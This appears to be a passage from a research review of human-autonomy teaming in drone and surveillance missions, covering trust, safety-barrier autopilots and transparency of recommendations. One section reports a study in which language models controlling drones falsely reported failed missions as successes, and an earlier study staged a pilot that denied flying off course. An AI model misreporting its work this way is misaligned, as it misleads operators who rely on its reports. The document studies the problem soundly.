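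This is better evidence that habits spread than the comparison with the software pilot. The quicker requests had stopped by the time the missions began, so a change in the pilot's script can't explain the difference. The two people must have kept up a habit they had learned in training, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they learned it from the slides, the pilot's example, or both.

Crews with coordination training also handled targets more efficiently than those with ordinary training (*p* = 0.007). The *p*-value is probably too low, because the analysis seems to treat more than 900 scores for individual targets as independent, although they came from only 30 crews.

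In some of the staged failures, the equipment failed, for example when the photographer's screen lost its flight data or the link from photographer to pilot went dead. In others, the pilot malfunctioned, for example by repeatedly asking for information it had already received, or by flying to an enemy waypoint while reporting that it was on course. Coordination training helped only with the pilot's failures (*p* = 0.024 compared with ordinary training), although Johnson and colleagues had expected it to help with the equipment failures.

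The researchers suggest that the training taught a fixed routine, while an equipment failure forced the crew to depart from it, for instance by sending a message through the third member. When the pilot was confused, the crew only had to keep repeating information and send messages promptly. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and each crew faced only three failures by the pilot. The result needs to be replicated before anyone designs training around it.

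### Trust after the pilot fails

The crews that learned about the pilot's faults were told that it was still under development and would make mistakes. In their practice mission, the pilot was slow to respond to a message, and a researcher told them to resend it because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

After the fifth mission, these crews agreed with the statement "I trusted the pilot" significantly more than the other two groups did. Their trust had stayed about the same since the first mission. A longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill showed no significant effect, so the evidence for a difference in trust comes from one question.

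Crews that received the warnings overcame no more failures than crews with ordinary training. Crews with coordination training overcame more of the AI pilot's failures, but trusted it less at the end than the warned crews did. As in several of the alert experiments, trust and performance did not change together. Only the AI pilot could fly the drone, so people had to keep working with it whether they trusted it or not. Trust might matter more if they could take over the controls.

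It is also doubtful that the warnings made trust more accurate. Trust is well calibrated when it matches the machine's reliability, but the study didn't compare the two. If the training had lowered people's expectations, trust would likely have been lower after the first mission, but the groups differed significantly only at the end.

An earlier study, *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019), tracked trust over a longer period. Its 22 crews flew ten missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart, and an experimenter again posed as a software pilot. Crews overcame about 65% of the equipment failures and 64% of the pilot's failures. Only 41% of crews recognised and reported a simulated cyberattack in the last mission, when the pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied doing so.

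Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.1 to 3.5 on a five-point scale between the two sessions. The paper defines 5 as strong agreement in one place and strong disagreement in another. Strong agreement fits the other answers better, because otherwise people would have trusted the supposed software more than each other. Every crew faced failures, so the experiment can't show whether trust fell because of the failures or because crews had more experience with a limited pilot.

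McNeese and colleagues also report that low-performing crews trusted the pilot less than the others. This finding rests on one of 25 questions, which asked whether people would tell the pilot about their own mistakes, and the difference was significant only between low- and medium-performing crews. Even if the link is real, poor performance could just as easily have caused the low trust as resulted from it.

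### What a language model would change

None of these experiments used a language model as the pilot. Current models can read abbreviations, misspellings and details split over several messages, so crews would no longer need to copy sample sentences to work around the software pilot's limited English.

A chat model normally produces text only after it receives a message, so a language model acting as the pilot would wait to be asked unless its designers gave it other triggers. For example, they could have the program check every few seconds whether the pilot lacks a destination, or whether the photographer needs an altitude that the pilot could already provide. These checks require a record of what each crew member needs and already knows, much like the one the spaceship robots shared.

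An experiment with a current model could separate the effects of the AI pilot's language from those of its anticipation. Researchers could test four versions of the pilot, combining fluent or restricted English with early or late messages, and count the two people's messages separately from the pilot's. If people volunteered more information with the early pilot than with the late one, even when both used restricted English, that would show the pilot's timing had changed their habits.

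## An automated pilot that avoids threats without asking

An automated pilot can also help its crew by acting early, without exchanging messages. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested this in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024). An analyst with no pilot training looked for armed enemy ships among fishing and cargo ships while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. In some missions the analyst had to keep the aircraft away from the enemy's weapons, and in others the pilot did this by itself.

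### An analyst in the cabin

The analyst sat in a simulated aircraft cabin, with a view of the sea off San Diego through the windows and a map of the ships on a 20-inch screen. Ground crews now fly most surveillance missions remotely, but the researchers think armed forces might send analysts up in self-flying aircraft when satellite links are unavailable.

Participants did most of their tasks on screen with a mouse, as a remote operator would, so the results on how they divided their attention between the ships and the aircraft should apply fairly well to remote operators. The results on trust and acceptable risk may not, because an analyst aboard a real aircraft could die if the automated pilot failed, while a remote operator would lose only the drone. The experiment also didn't include the delayed or broken links that remote operators have to cope with, or the several aircraft they may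 supervise.

*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, a companion paper by the same team, reports a study of 27 participants, 22 of whom had no flying experience. Each did eight missions: four with 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and four harder ones with 20 ships moving at 15 knots and a more complicated search pattern.

The aircraft had to come close enough to each ship for its sensors to identify it. Every enemy ship had a circular weapon range, and the aircraft took damage whenever it was inside one. The main comparison was between two versions of the pilot:

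- **Waypoint.** The pilot flew a fixed search pattern unless the analyst clicked on a new destination. As Agbeyibor and colleagues put it in their conference slides, the analyst had complete authority over navigation and was responsible for avoiding enemy ships.
- **Avoidance.** The pilot took the same instructions but steered around weapon ranges. It showed its detour on the map and didn't ask for approval.

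In the remaining missions, the pilot either could refuse the analyst's destinations or offered improved search patterns for the analyst to approve.

### Keeping the aircraft outside a circle

The avoidance pilot used a method called a control barrier function. It starts with a number, *h*(*x*), that measures how safe the aircraft's current state *x* is. For one enemy ship,

*h* = *d*² − *R*²,

where *d* is the distance from the aircraft to the ship and *R* is the radius of the ship's weapon range. Outside the circle *h* is positive, on the edge it is zero, and inside it is negative. The safe set is every state with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0.

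To keep the aircraft in this set, the method limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the ship, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the condition holds throughout, *h* at time *t* is at least *h*(0) × e^(−*γt*), which never reaches zero. An aircraft that starts outside the circle therefore stays outside.

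For a ship that isn't moving, d*h*/d*t* equals −2*dc*, where *c* is the speed at which the aircraft approaches it. The condition then becomes a speed limit:

*c* ≤ *γ*(*d*² − *R*²) / (2*d*).

Take an invented example with a weapon range of 5 km and a *γ* of 1 per minute.

| Distance to the ship | *h* | Fastest approach allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 75 | 3.75 km per minute |
| 8 km | 39 | 2.44 km per minute |
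| 6 km | 11 | 0.92 km per minute |
| 5 km | 0 | 0 |

The search pattern or the analyst's click produces a planned command, *û*. At every moment, the pilot looks for the command *u* that changes the plan as little as possible while meeting the condition for every enemy ship *i*:

minimise ‖*u* − *û*‖² subject to d*hᵢ*/d*t* ≥ −*γhᵢ* for all *i*.

If the plan already meets every condition, the pilot does not change it. Suppose instead that the aircraft is 6 km from the ship and the plan is to fly at 2.4 km per minute towards it and 1.8 km per minute across its front, a total speed of 3 km per minute. The optimisation cuts the approach speed to 0.92 km per minute and keeps the crossing speed at 1.8. The aircraft turns away from the ship and slows to about 2 km per minute, so avoiding the danger takes extra time.

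The example assumes that the aircraft can change its velocity instantly, but the simulated aircraft needed time to turn. The example also leaves out A*, a path-finding algorithm that the pilot used alongside the barrier method. Without such a planner, an aircraft heading straight for a ship would only slow down, because turning to either side would be a bigger change to the plan.

### When the conditions contradict each other

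Each enemy ship adds a condition, and sometimes no command can meet them all. Suppose the aircraft is midway between two enemy ships, one 5.2 km to the east and the other 5.2 km to the west, and both are sailing towards it at 15 knots (0.46 km per minute). Their circles are still 400 metres apart. At this distance, the condition allows the gap between the aircraft and either ship to shrink by at most 0.20 km per minute, but the ships' movement alone exceeds that. The aircraft would therefore have to fly west at 0.27 km per minute or more to meet the condition for the eastern ship, and east at least that fast to meet the condition for the western one.

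No command does both. About 26 seconds later the circles begin to overlap. If the aircraft is still between the ships, it is then inside both weapon ranges, and moving away from one ship takes it closer to the other.

The optimisation can have no solution even when the aircraft has a way out. If the aircraft in this example were already flying north at 3 km per minute, it could leave the gap before the circles reached it. The optimisation rules out this command because flying north doesn't immediately increase the distance to either ship. A person looking at the map might well see the escape route.

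Agbeyibor and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs ships to be far enough apart for only one condition to matter at a time. With 20 ships moving at 15 knots, the ships were sometimes too close together for this.

### Less damage and longer missions

In the easier missions, the aircraft took almost no damage with either pilot. In the harder ones, damage rose with the waypoint pilot but mostly stayed low with the avoidance pilot. Missions took longer with the avoidance pilot, by as much as 20% according to a follow-up paper from the same group. The 2024 paper doesn't give significance tests for either difference.

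The researchers combined damage *D* and mission time *T* into a score from 0 to 1:

score = (2 − *D*/*D*max − *T*/*T*max) / 2,

where *D*max and *T*max are the highest values for any participant. They measured the spread of scores by the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half.

| Spread of scores | Waypoint | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Easier missions | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Harder missions | 0.163 | 0.057 |

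The avoidance pilot made results vary much less in the harder missions. Agbeyibor and colleagues argue that a narrow spread ensures a minimum quality even from the least skilled analyst. But the interquartile range excludes the worst quarter of the scores, where a weak analyst or a failed pilot would appear. In the harder missions with avoidance, ten damage scores were outliers. Failures of the avoidance method caused five of them, and the researchers left the other five off their plot. Each person flew one such mission, so the outliers make up more than a third of the scores.

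The score also gives damage and time equal weight. It divides damage by the worst anyone took, so one disastrous mission makes everyone else's damage look small. The researchers note that a commander might care more about speed when nobody is aboard. For a cheap drone, the longer missions could then outweigh the benefit of avoiding threats.

### Gaze and trust

Eye-tracking glasses recorded whether participants were looking at the screen, out of the window or elsewhere. They looked at the screen more in the harder missions (*p* = 0.02), and about the same amount with each of the two pilots.

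Participants filled in the trust questionnaire only once, after all their missions, so it can't show which pilot they trusted more. In interviews, they said they liked being able to leave navigation to the avoidance pilot while they classified ships. Most would trust it with general flying in real life but not with precise navigation near enemy ships. Those who had seen it fail said they trusted it less afterwards. Agbeyibor and colleagues call this calibration, but they didn't compare anyone's trust with how often the pilot failed.

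People mainly complained that they couldn't tell what the automated pilot was doing. When the aircraft didn't turn immediately, some thought the pilot had ignored their clicks. The aircraft needed room to turn, but the map showed its path as a straight line. Drawing the actual curve would probably have prevented some of this distrust without changing how the aircraft flew. The version that could refuse destinations annoyed people most, because it gave no reason for refusing.

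### One question per mission

The researchers tested situation awareness with one question after each mission. In the easier missions, operators answered correctly about as often with either pilot. In the harder missions, they did so much less often with the pilot that avoided threats.

| Pilot in the harder missions | Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | How many enemy ships appeared? | 70.3% |
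| Avoidance | Which quarter of the area had the fewest ships? | 44.4% |

These percentages correspond to 19 and 12 of the 27 participants answering correctly. The companion paper reports a significant difference (*p* = 0.014), but a simple comparison of these counts gives *p* ≈ 0.05.

A more serious problem is that the two questions tested different knowledge. People flying with the waypoint pilot had to steer around enemy ships, so they had good reason to keep count of them, and the marking allowed a small error. Neither task required anyone to know which quarter was emptiest, and the answer could change as the ships moved. The second question may have been harder, and a *p*-value cannot separate the effect of the question from the effect of the pilot.

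Avoidance may still have reduced awareness, since people tend to know less about a task once a machine does it. Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the pilot or had too much to do. Researchers could test whether avoidance reduced awareness by drawing several questions at random from the same list for both pilots. The FleetScape study came closer to doing this.

### A pilot that failed without warning

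When the optimisation had no solution, the avoidance pilot gave no warning and flew on, in some cases straight into an enemy's weapon range. Analysts who didn't give it a new course took damage. They had been relying on its silence as a sign that all was well.

Agbeyibor and colleagues regard this as over-reliance. That may be unfair to the analysts, who were classifying up to 20 moving ships and had no signal that anything was wrong. In some of these cases, the aircraft may also have had no safe course left by the time the danger appeared on the map. It would help to know how long each analyst had to react and whether a new destination could still have saved the aircraft.

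This failure should have been easy to report, because optimisation software normally returns an error code when it finds no solution, whereas a detector produces no such signal when it misses a target. The version of the pilot that refused destinations already used an alert on the display to announce each refusal. A similar alert for failed avoidance would have prompted the analyst to take over, and would probably have been rare.

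Even with an alert, an analyst might have only seconds to find a way to avoid a threat. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a method that always has an escape ready. They point out that limits on an aircraft's controls make it hard to guarantee safety, because an aircraft may still be outside a forbidden area but already too close to turn away in time.

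Their software therefore keeps simulating a prepared backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from the aircraft's current state. It treats the state as safe only if the manoeuvre would stay within every limit and end in a condition that the aircraft can hold. As the margin shrinks, the software blends the pilot's command with the backup:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command.

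Here *λ* rises from 0, when the pilot has full control, to 1, when the backup takes over completely. The software doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem in flight, so it can't fail the way the Georgia Tech pilot did, by not finding a solution.

Singletary and colleagues tested this on a modified F-16 fighter in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot aboard tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and permitted area, and the software kept the aircraft within them every time. Those limits were known in advance, but enemy ships move, so the safety of a backup manoeuvre near them would depend on how accurately the software predicted where they were going.

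### Avoidance that depends on the operator's gaze

The Georgia Tech group's follow-up, *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), addressed the long missions but not the silent failures. In this version, *γ* rose while the analyst was looking at the screen and fell while they looked elsewhere. A higher *γ* lets the aircraft approach ships faster and pass closer to them. In a study with 21 participants, this kept damage low without making missions longer. Workload was lower than with the waypoint pilot but higher than with ordinary avoidance.

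*γ* could rise to 100 times its lowest value. In the invented example above, that would let the aircraft keep approaching at 2.4 km per minute until it was about 24 metres from the edge of the circle, much too late for a real aircraft to turn. The ships stayed still and were far apart, so contradictory conditions never arose, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with many moving ships close together.

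The method assumes that people take in what they look at, as do the gaze-based cues for convoy commanders. In the 2024 study, participants looked at the screen about equally with both pilots, but in the harder missions they gave fewer correct answers when the pilot avoided threats. If that drop was real, tracking their gaze would not have detected it, and the software would have taken more risks while the analyst understood less.

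### Failures reported as successes

An automated pilot can also report a failed mission to the operator as a success. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) measured how often language models did this when they controlled drones. Each model received one request in plain English, such as "fly a square with 60-metre sides and land". It then chose from 98 tools for commanding the drone and reading its data. A server checked every command against safety limits before passing it to the drone's autopilot, which flew the drone.

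The researchers judged each trial from the drone's recorded position, altitude and other data, and noted the model's final report separately, which let them count false reports. In the main part of the study, eleven model configurations, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, attempted each mission five times on each of two simulated autopilots. Smaller sets of trials and 27 trials on real drones brought the total to 1,037 scored trials.

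The models failed 123 trials (12%) and reported 62 of those failures as successes. If every passed trial also ended in a report of success, about 1 in 16 reports of success would be false. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some missions required something dangerous and a model could pass them by refusing to fly.

In 30 of the 62 trials with false reports, the model repeated a success message that the researchers' server had written. Some of these messages described a mission as complete when the drone had never flown it. The other 32 false reports were the models' own mistakes. One model reported its mission complete when the drone should have been at the launch point, but the same message gave its position as 1,209 metres away.

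The most common failure was sending the next command before the drone had arrived. The server's "success" response to a movement command meant only that the autopilot had accepted it, and the command's description included an instruction to check for arrival. Models skipped this check in 20 failed trials and reported all 20 as successes. They made no false claims in 18 failed trials where the error was plainly visible to them.

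These figures don't include every false statement. In 110 simulated trials, models were told to hover for about ten seconds, and they came within two seconds of that in only 26. All 110 counted as passes because the scoring ignored duration. On real drones, some models reported hovering for ten seconds when the hover had lasted between 2.6 and 5.1 seconds. They had no clock, and had used a command to hold position as if it were a command to wait.

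A script launched the trials and no operator had to act on the reports, so the study can't show how many people would have believed them. But a false report could easily do more harm than no report. A message that the drone has landed at its launch point gives an operator who might otherwise check the map a reason not to.

Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that whichever part of the system tracks the mission should also report the mission's status. For example, ordinary code could compare the drone's position with its destination before the operator gets a report. Better models may make fewer mistakes of their own, but they would still need accurate information from the server.

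### Introducing people to an AI teammate

Operators might catch more of these errors if they knew how their AI teammate worked. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of teaching operators this. Sixty people, nearly all regular video-game players, each flew a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside another controlled by a rule-based program. Each human-AI pair had four minutes per round to find targets and identify hostile weapons.

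Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range. The program's aircraft withstood damage better, so it made sense to give it the dangerous work. Participants could let the program choose its own targets, or they could set its priorities or send it to a particular point.

Twenty people read a six-page description of the program, including its strengths, weaknesses and decision rules. Another twenty had a practice round with it. The last twenty learned only the commands and practised without it. Everyone then played four scored rounds.

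| | Description | Practice together | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Quiz about the program (out of 3) | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

Neither method produced a clear gain in scores, and the differences in the quiz were not significant (*p* = 0.37). The quiz had only three questions. If each offered two answers, as at least one did, people who guessed would average 1.5, the same as the untrained group.

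Both prepared groups were more likely than the untrained group to give the program the dangerous work (*p* = 0.02), mainly in the first two rounds. The untrained group began to do the same later, so preparation seems to have helped people find this strategy sooner than they would have on their own.

People who had read the description tended to leave all the danger to the program. This usually earned them about 1,300 points, with 600 for finding the targets and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. To score much higher, a team had to identify everything before time ran out, which required the human to take risks too. Bowers and colleagues see this group as too cautious. That judgement depends on the game's scoring. Many players who took the risk lost more points than they gained, and a real crew would value an undamaged aircraft differently.

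The practice group was more willing to let the program choose its own targets because they had seen what it did. Some people in the other groups avoided this mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment in a scored round. But the practice group also reported significantly more effort and frustration than the other groups. Seven of the 60 participants sent the program so many instructions that they neglected their own aircraft, and often took heavy damage as a result.

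In interviews, people said it was most useful to know how the program chose its targets and what it did better or worse than they did. Most found the exact formulas too complicated to use while flying. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a written description with structured training and time to experiment, but didn't test the combination.

They also didn't stage malfunctions, so it is unclear whether either method would prepare people for a pilot that fails silently. Warning the reconnaissance-drone crews about a supposed AI pilot's faults didn't measurably help them, so practising an actual failure might work better. An analyst could fly a training mission in which enemy ships close in from both sides, the avoidance pilot stops avoiding them, and the only sign of the failure is the aircraft's course on the map.

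## Recommendations with and without reasons

The players in the study by Bowers and colleagues most wanted to know how their AI teammate chose its targets, and they had to learn this before the mission. Software can also give its reasons with each recommendation, so that the operator can judge each one instead of deciding how far to trust the system in general.

### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army, divides what a machine can show into three levels, modelled on the three parts of situation awareness. In the invented examples, software proposes a detour for a drone.

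- **Level 1** is the machine's current state, its goal and what it proposes: "Send drone 2 round the north side."
- **Level 2** is its reasoning and the limits it took into account: "The direct route crosses a no-fly zone."
- **Level 3** is what it expects to happen and how sure it is: "Arrival four minutes later, or seven if the wind picks up."

An operator doesn't always need all three. Someone short of time may manage with the proposal and the expected outcome.

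Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency always to raise trust, because people should trust a machine less if a display reveals that it is unreliable. The aim is for operators to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. They also suggested that a display could partly offset the extra reading that transparency requires by doing calculations for the operator.

Early tests with several vehicles gave conflicting results. In 2016, Mercado and colleagues found that people made better use of a planner's advice when they saw more of its reasoning and predictions. They did not take longer or report more workload. In 2021, however, Bhaskara and colleagues found that more transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

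### One mission in the Western Australian experiments

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments using almost the same task, designed in consultation with Australia's defence researchers. The participants, nearly all students, choose one of two uninhabited vehicles for each mission. The vehicles may travel by air, land or water.

Each vehicle has scores for travel time, how easily others can spot it, and the fuel it needs. Lower is better for all three. Percentages show how much each score matters in that mission. Hazards on a vehicle's route, such as a storm, raise or lower its scores, but hazards elsewhere do not affect them. In effect, the right vehicle is the one that does better on the scores whose percentages add up to more. Here is an invented mission.

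| | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 20% | 50 | 30 + 14 = 44 |
| Ease of being spotted | 40% | 35 | 48 − 20 = 28 |
| Fuel | 40% | 30 | 42 |

Vehicle 2 is the right choice because it does better on travel time and on being hard to spot, which together carry 60% of the weight.

Software called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and lists the other as Plan B. It sometimes overlooks a hazard or misjudges its size. If it overlooked the 20-point reduction here, it would give vehicle 2 a score of 48 for being spotted and wrongly recommend vehicle 1. If it overlooked the 14-point delay instead, it would still recommend the right vehicle. The researchers included some such harmless errors so that people could not reject a plan whenever they found a mistake.

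With low transparency, the display shows only how heavily the Recommender weighted each score. With high transparency, it also labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each score and shows the Recommender's final figures in a bar chart. The chart has a symbol for every hazard the Recommender counted, with the number it added or subtracted. In the example, a participant would see no hazard symbol above the bar for vehicle 2's score on being spotted, although the map shows a hazard on its route. With low transparency, the participant would have to work out the scores to find this error.

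### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested 193 people on 120 missions each. The Recommender was fully correct in 65% of missions for some people and 90% for others. The study compared high transparency with medium transparency, which showed the final scores but not how the Recommender had reached them.

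Correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds with high transparency and 18.0 seconds with medium. Workload was also lower with high transparency, at 53.0 out of 100 compared with 57.6. People used good advice correctly 94% of the time with high transparency and 88% with medium. The benefit was concentrated among those with the less reliable Recommender, who made poorer use of its good advice with medium transparency.

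To use good advice correctly, participants had to choose the right vehicle and also say whether the information behind the advice was accurate. The high-transparency display showed exactly what they needed to judge that accuracy, so some of the gain may reflect better checking of the display rather than better choices of vehicle.

High transparency did not help people reject wrong plans. With the more reliable Recommender, they rejected 65% with high transparency and 67% with medium. With the less reliable one, they rejected 76% with high transparency. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people checked the reasons less closely when the Recommender was usually right. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The reported *p*-value of 0.02 for the drop from 76% to 65% seems to come from a one-sided test, and the overall effect of reliability on rejections was not significant. The more reliable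 version also made errors in only 12 missions, and some of those errors were harmless, so each person had very few wrong plans to reject.

Trust depended on reliability, averaging 3.14 out of 5 with the more reliable Recommender and 2.30 with the less reliable one. Transparency had no significant effect on trust, which fits the army report's view that transparency need not raise it. However, the instructions had described one version as "highly reliable" and the other as "only reasonably reliable", so some of the difference in trust may have existed before the first mission.

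Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students a Recommender that chose the right vehicle 75% of the time. Each student did 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency, and had up to 25 seconds per mission.

| Average for 131 people | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted | 86% | 91% |
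| Wrong plans rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Every difference was significant except the one for wrong plans. At these rates, with a 75% reliable Recommender, students chose the right vehicle in about 82.5% of missions with low transparency and 86.5% with high. Nearly all of the four-point gain came from students accepting more of the right plans.

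In 20 practice missions without any advice, the same students had chosen correctly about 83% of the time and taken about 14 seconds. Advice with little explanation seems to have made them faster but no more accurate. The advice's true effect may be slightly worse, because the students did the practice missions first, when they had the least experience.

Trust rose with transparency this time, although the Recommender was wrong equally often in both conditions. In their trust ratings, students may have been judging how useful it was. But they also became more inclined to agree with its advice, whether right or wrong.

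### Why confidence labels didn't help

About half of those students also saw the Recommender's confidence rating for each plan. Plans rated "highly confident" were right 90% of the time and those rated "somewhat confident" 60% of the time, and the students learned these percentages in training.

The confidence labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but students did pay attention to them. They rejected 74% of the wrong plans labelled somewhat confident and 64% of those labelled highly confident. They also accepted fewer of the right plans labelled somewhat confident (87% against 91%), so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

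Students would have gained little accuracy by accepting every "highly confident" plan. They would have been right on 90% of those plans, compared with the roughly 88% they achieved, and their total score would have risen by less than one percentage point if their other judgements had stayed the same. On the "somewhat confident" plans, they were right about 82% of the time, far more often than if they had accepted or rejected them all.

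Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 study of pilots by McGuirl and Sarter, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less likely to follow bad advice. A confidence label is more useful when people can infer from it that they should do the opposite of what the machine recommends. The students' advice, at 60%, was still right more often than not, so they had to work out the answer anyway.

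### Reasons without a recommendation

Some researchers argue that a recommendation discourages people from thinking, and that software should show its analysis and let them choose. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. One group saw no analysis, another saw the final scores, and a third group also saw how the software had calculated them. Each student did 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without.

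Students chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. Students and software together did better than either alone, unlike in Lin's tank task.

When students had recommendations, those who also saw the analysis were right 91% of the time, compared with roughly 85% for those who didn't. Without recommendations, the analysis made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the analysis improved decisions only alongside a recommendation. But they found no significant difference between its effects with and without recommendations (*p* = 0.28), so it may have helped a little in both cases.

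Students were slightly better at spotting errors in the analysis without a recommendation (94% against 93%). This supports the idea that a recommendation makes people check less, but the difference is less than one mission in 60.

The times and workload ratings also put the 2023 results in a different light.

| | No analysis | Final scores | Scores and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a correct decision | 14.2 s | 19.9 s | 15.7 s |
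| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |

Showing the calculation saved time compared with showing only the final scores, as it had in 2023, but students were fastest with no analysis. Showing only the final scores may be the worst of the three options, because people have to redo the calculation to check them.

The comparison with the no-analysis condition isn't quite fair, though, because students who saw the analysis also had to say whether it was accurate, and they probably checked it while choosing a vehicle. Participants in the 2024 study didn't have to make this judgement, and high transparency made them faster than low transparency did.

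### Letting people choose how much to see

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested whether people read reasons more carefully when they have asked for them. They ran two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, using a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. The researchers set the level of transparency in some missions and let the students choose it in others.

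Students chose high transparency in only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it added no waiting time. In the second experiment, almost a quarter of students never chose it. Having the choice didn't make them better at telling right plans from wrong ones. In the first experiment, they accepted 88% of right plans with low transparency, 92% with high transparency and 91% when they chose for themselves.

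Students tended to ask for more when a mission looked hard. The missions in which they did so had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. The stakes made no significant difference, although a wrong choice in a high-risk mission cost students more of their bonus.

A mission's difficulty may be a poor guide to when reasons are needed. Reasons are most useful when the Recommender is wrong, and it can miss a hazard in a mission that looks easy. A student who doesn't ask for the reasons is then less likely to notice the error. The experiments didn't test this explanation.

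Even when the researchers set the level, high transparency did not significantly improve students' overall ability to tell right plans from wrong ones in either experiment. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore pooled these results with four earlier experiments from their laboratory. Across all six experiments, high transparency made people more accurate and faster, lowered their workload and raised their trust, but it did not help them reject wrong plans. It also made them more likely to agree with the Recommender. This pattern is well supported for students doing this task, but all the evidence comes from one laboratory.

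### Asking an AI model to explain an alert

A conversation gives people even more control, because they can ask about whatever puzzles them. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues tested this in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (August 2026), using software that detects cyberattacks on drones, such as faked signals. Fifty-seven people with some knowledge of AI each reviewed 20 alerts after the incident, and six of the software's verdicts were wrong.

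One group saw only the verdicts. A second group also had a dashboard of charts showing which measurements had led to a verdict and what would have changed it. A third could question Llama 3.1, a language model Meta released in 2024, which used the same analyses to answer in ordinary sentences. Participants answered once before using these tools and again afterwards.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
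|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Decided correctly | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched to the software's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

The three groups differed significantly on all four measures. Nguyen and colleagues report no separate test comparing the conversation with the dashboard, so it is less certain that the conversation was worse. Each person saw only six wrong verdicts, so the figures in the last row are imprecise.

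Accepting every verdict from the model would have made 70% of decisions correct. People who could question the model did hardly better than that, and those with the dashboard did a little better.

If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, the averages show that explanations helped them accept right verdicts but not reject wrong ones, as in Western Australia. People given either kind of explanation accepted about 13 of the 14 right verdicts, compared with 10.6 for people given none. Of the 6 wrong verdicts, people accepted 4.2 with the dashboard, 4.8 with the conversation and 4.2 with no explanation.

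Trust ratings were almost identical for the conversation and the dashboard (4.23 and 4.20), so the questionnaire did not reveal that people in one group were abandoning correct answers more often. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that fluent answers made people less likely to check the evidence. A current model would probably explain the analyses better than Llama 3.1, but its answers might also be more persuasive when the verdict is wrong.

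They suggest making people check the model's claim before agreeing with it, for example by matching it to a trend in a chart. They haven't tested this yet. Checking would slow people down, which matters less in a review after the event than during a mission.

### Four drones explaining themselves

In all these experiments, people dealt with one decision at a time. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied explanations from several drones at once. The University of Notre Dame researchers made 90-second videos of a control screen for four search drones, with a map on one side and live video on the other. When a drone changed its behaviour, the screen showed why, for example, that mist had made it fly lower and slower.

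Seventy-eight online workers each watched one of five videos, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. The researchers then asked them what had happened.

In two of the videos, one drone reported mist while another reported finding a person. One video gave minimal explanations, which showed the event and the drone's response beside the drone's position on the map. The other gave detailed explanations in a box that also showed pictures from the drone's camera and changes to its flight.

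With minimal explanations, 64% of the online workers understood both events, compared with 48% with detailed explanations. Nearly everyone noticed at least one event, so the detail seems to have kept people from noticing the second. This evidence is weak, because if the workers were spread evenly over the videos, about 16 people saw each one and the gap amounts to two or three people. Median workload was no higher with detailed explanations (84.5 against 86.0).

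When only one drone reported something, over 80% of workers checked its video feed or said they wanted to, but when two drones did, only about 20% reported checking both feeds. One worker described missing things while looking from the map to the video.

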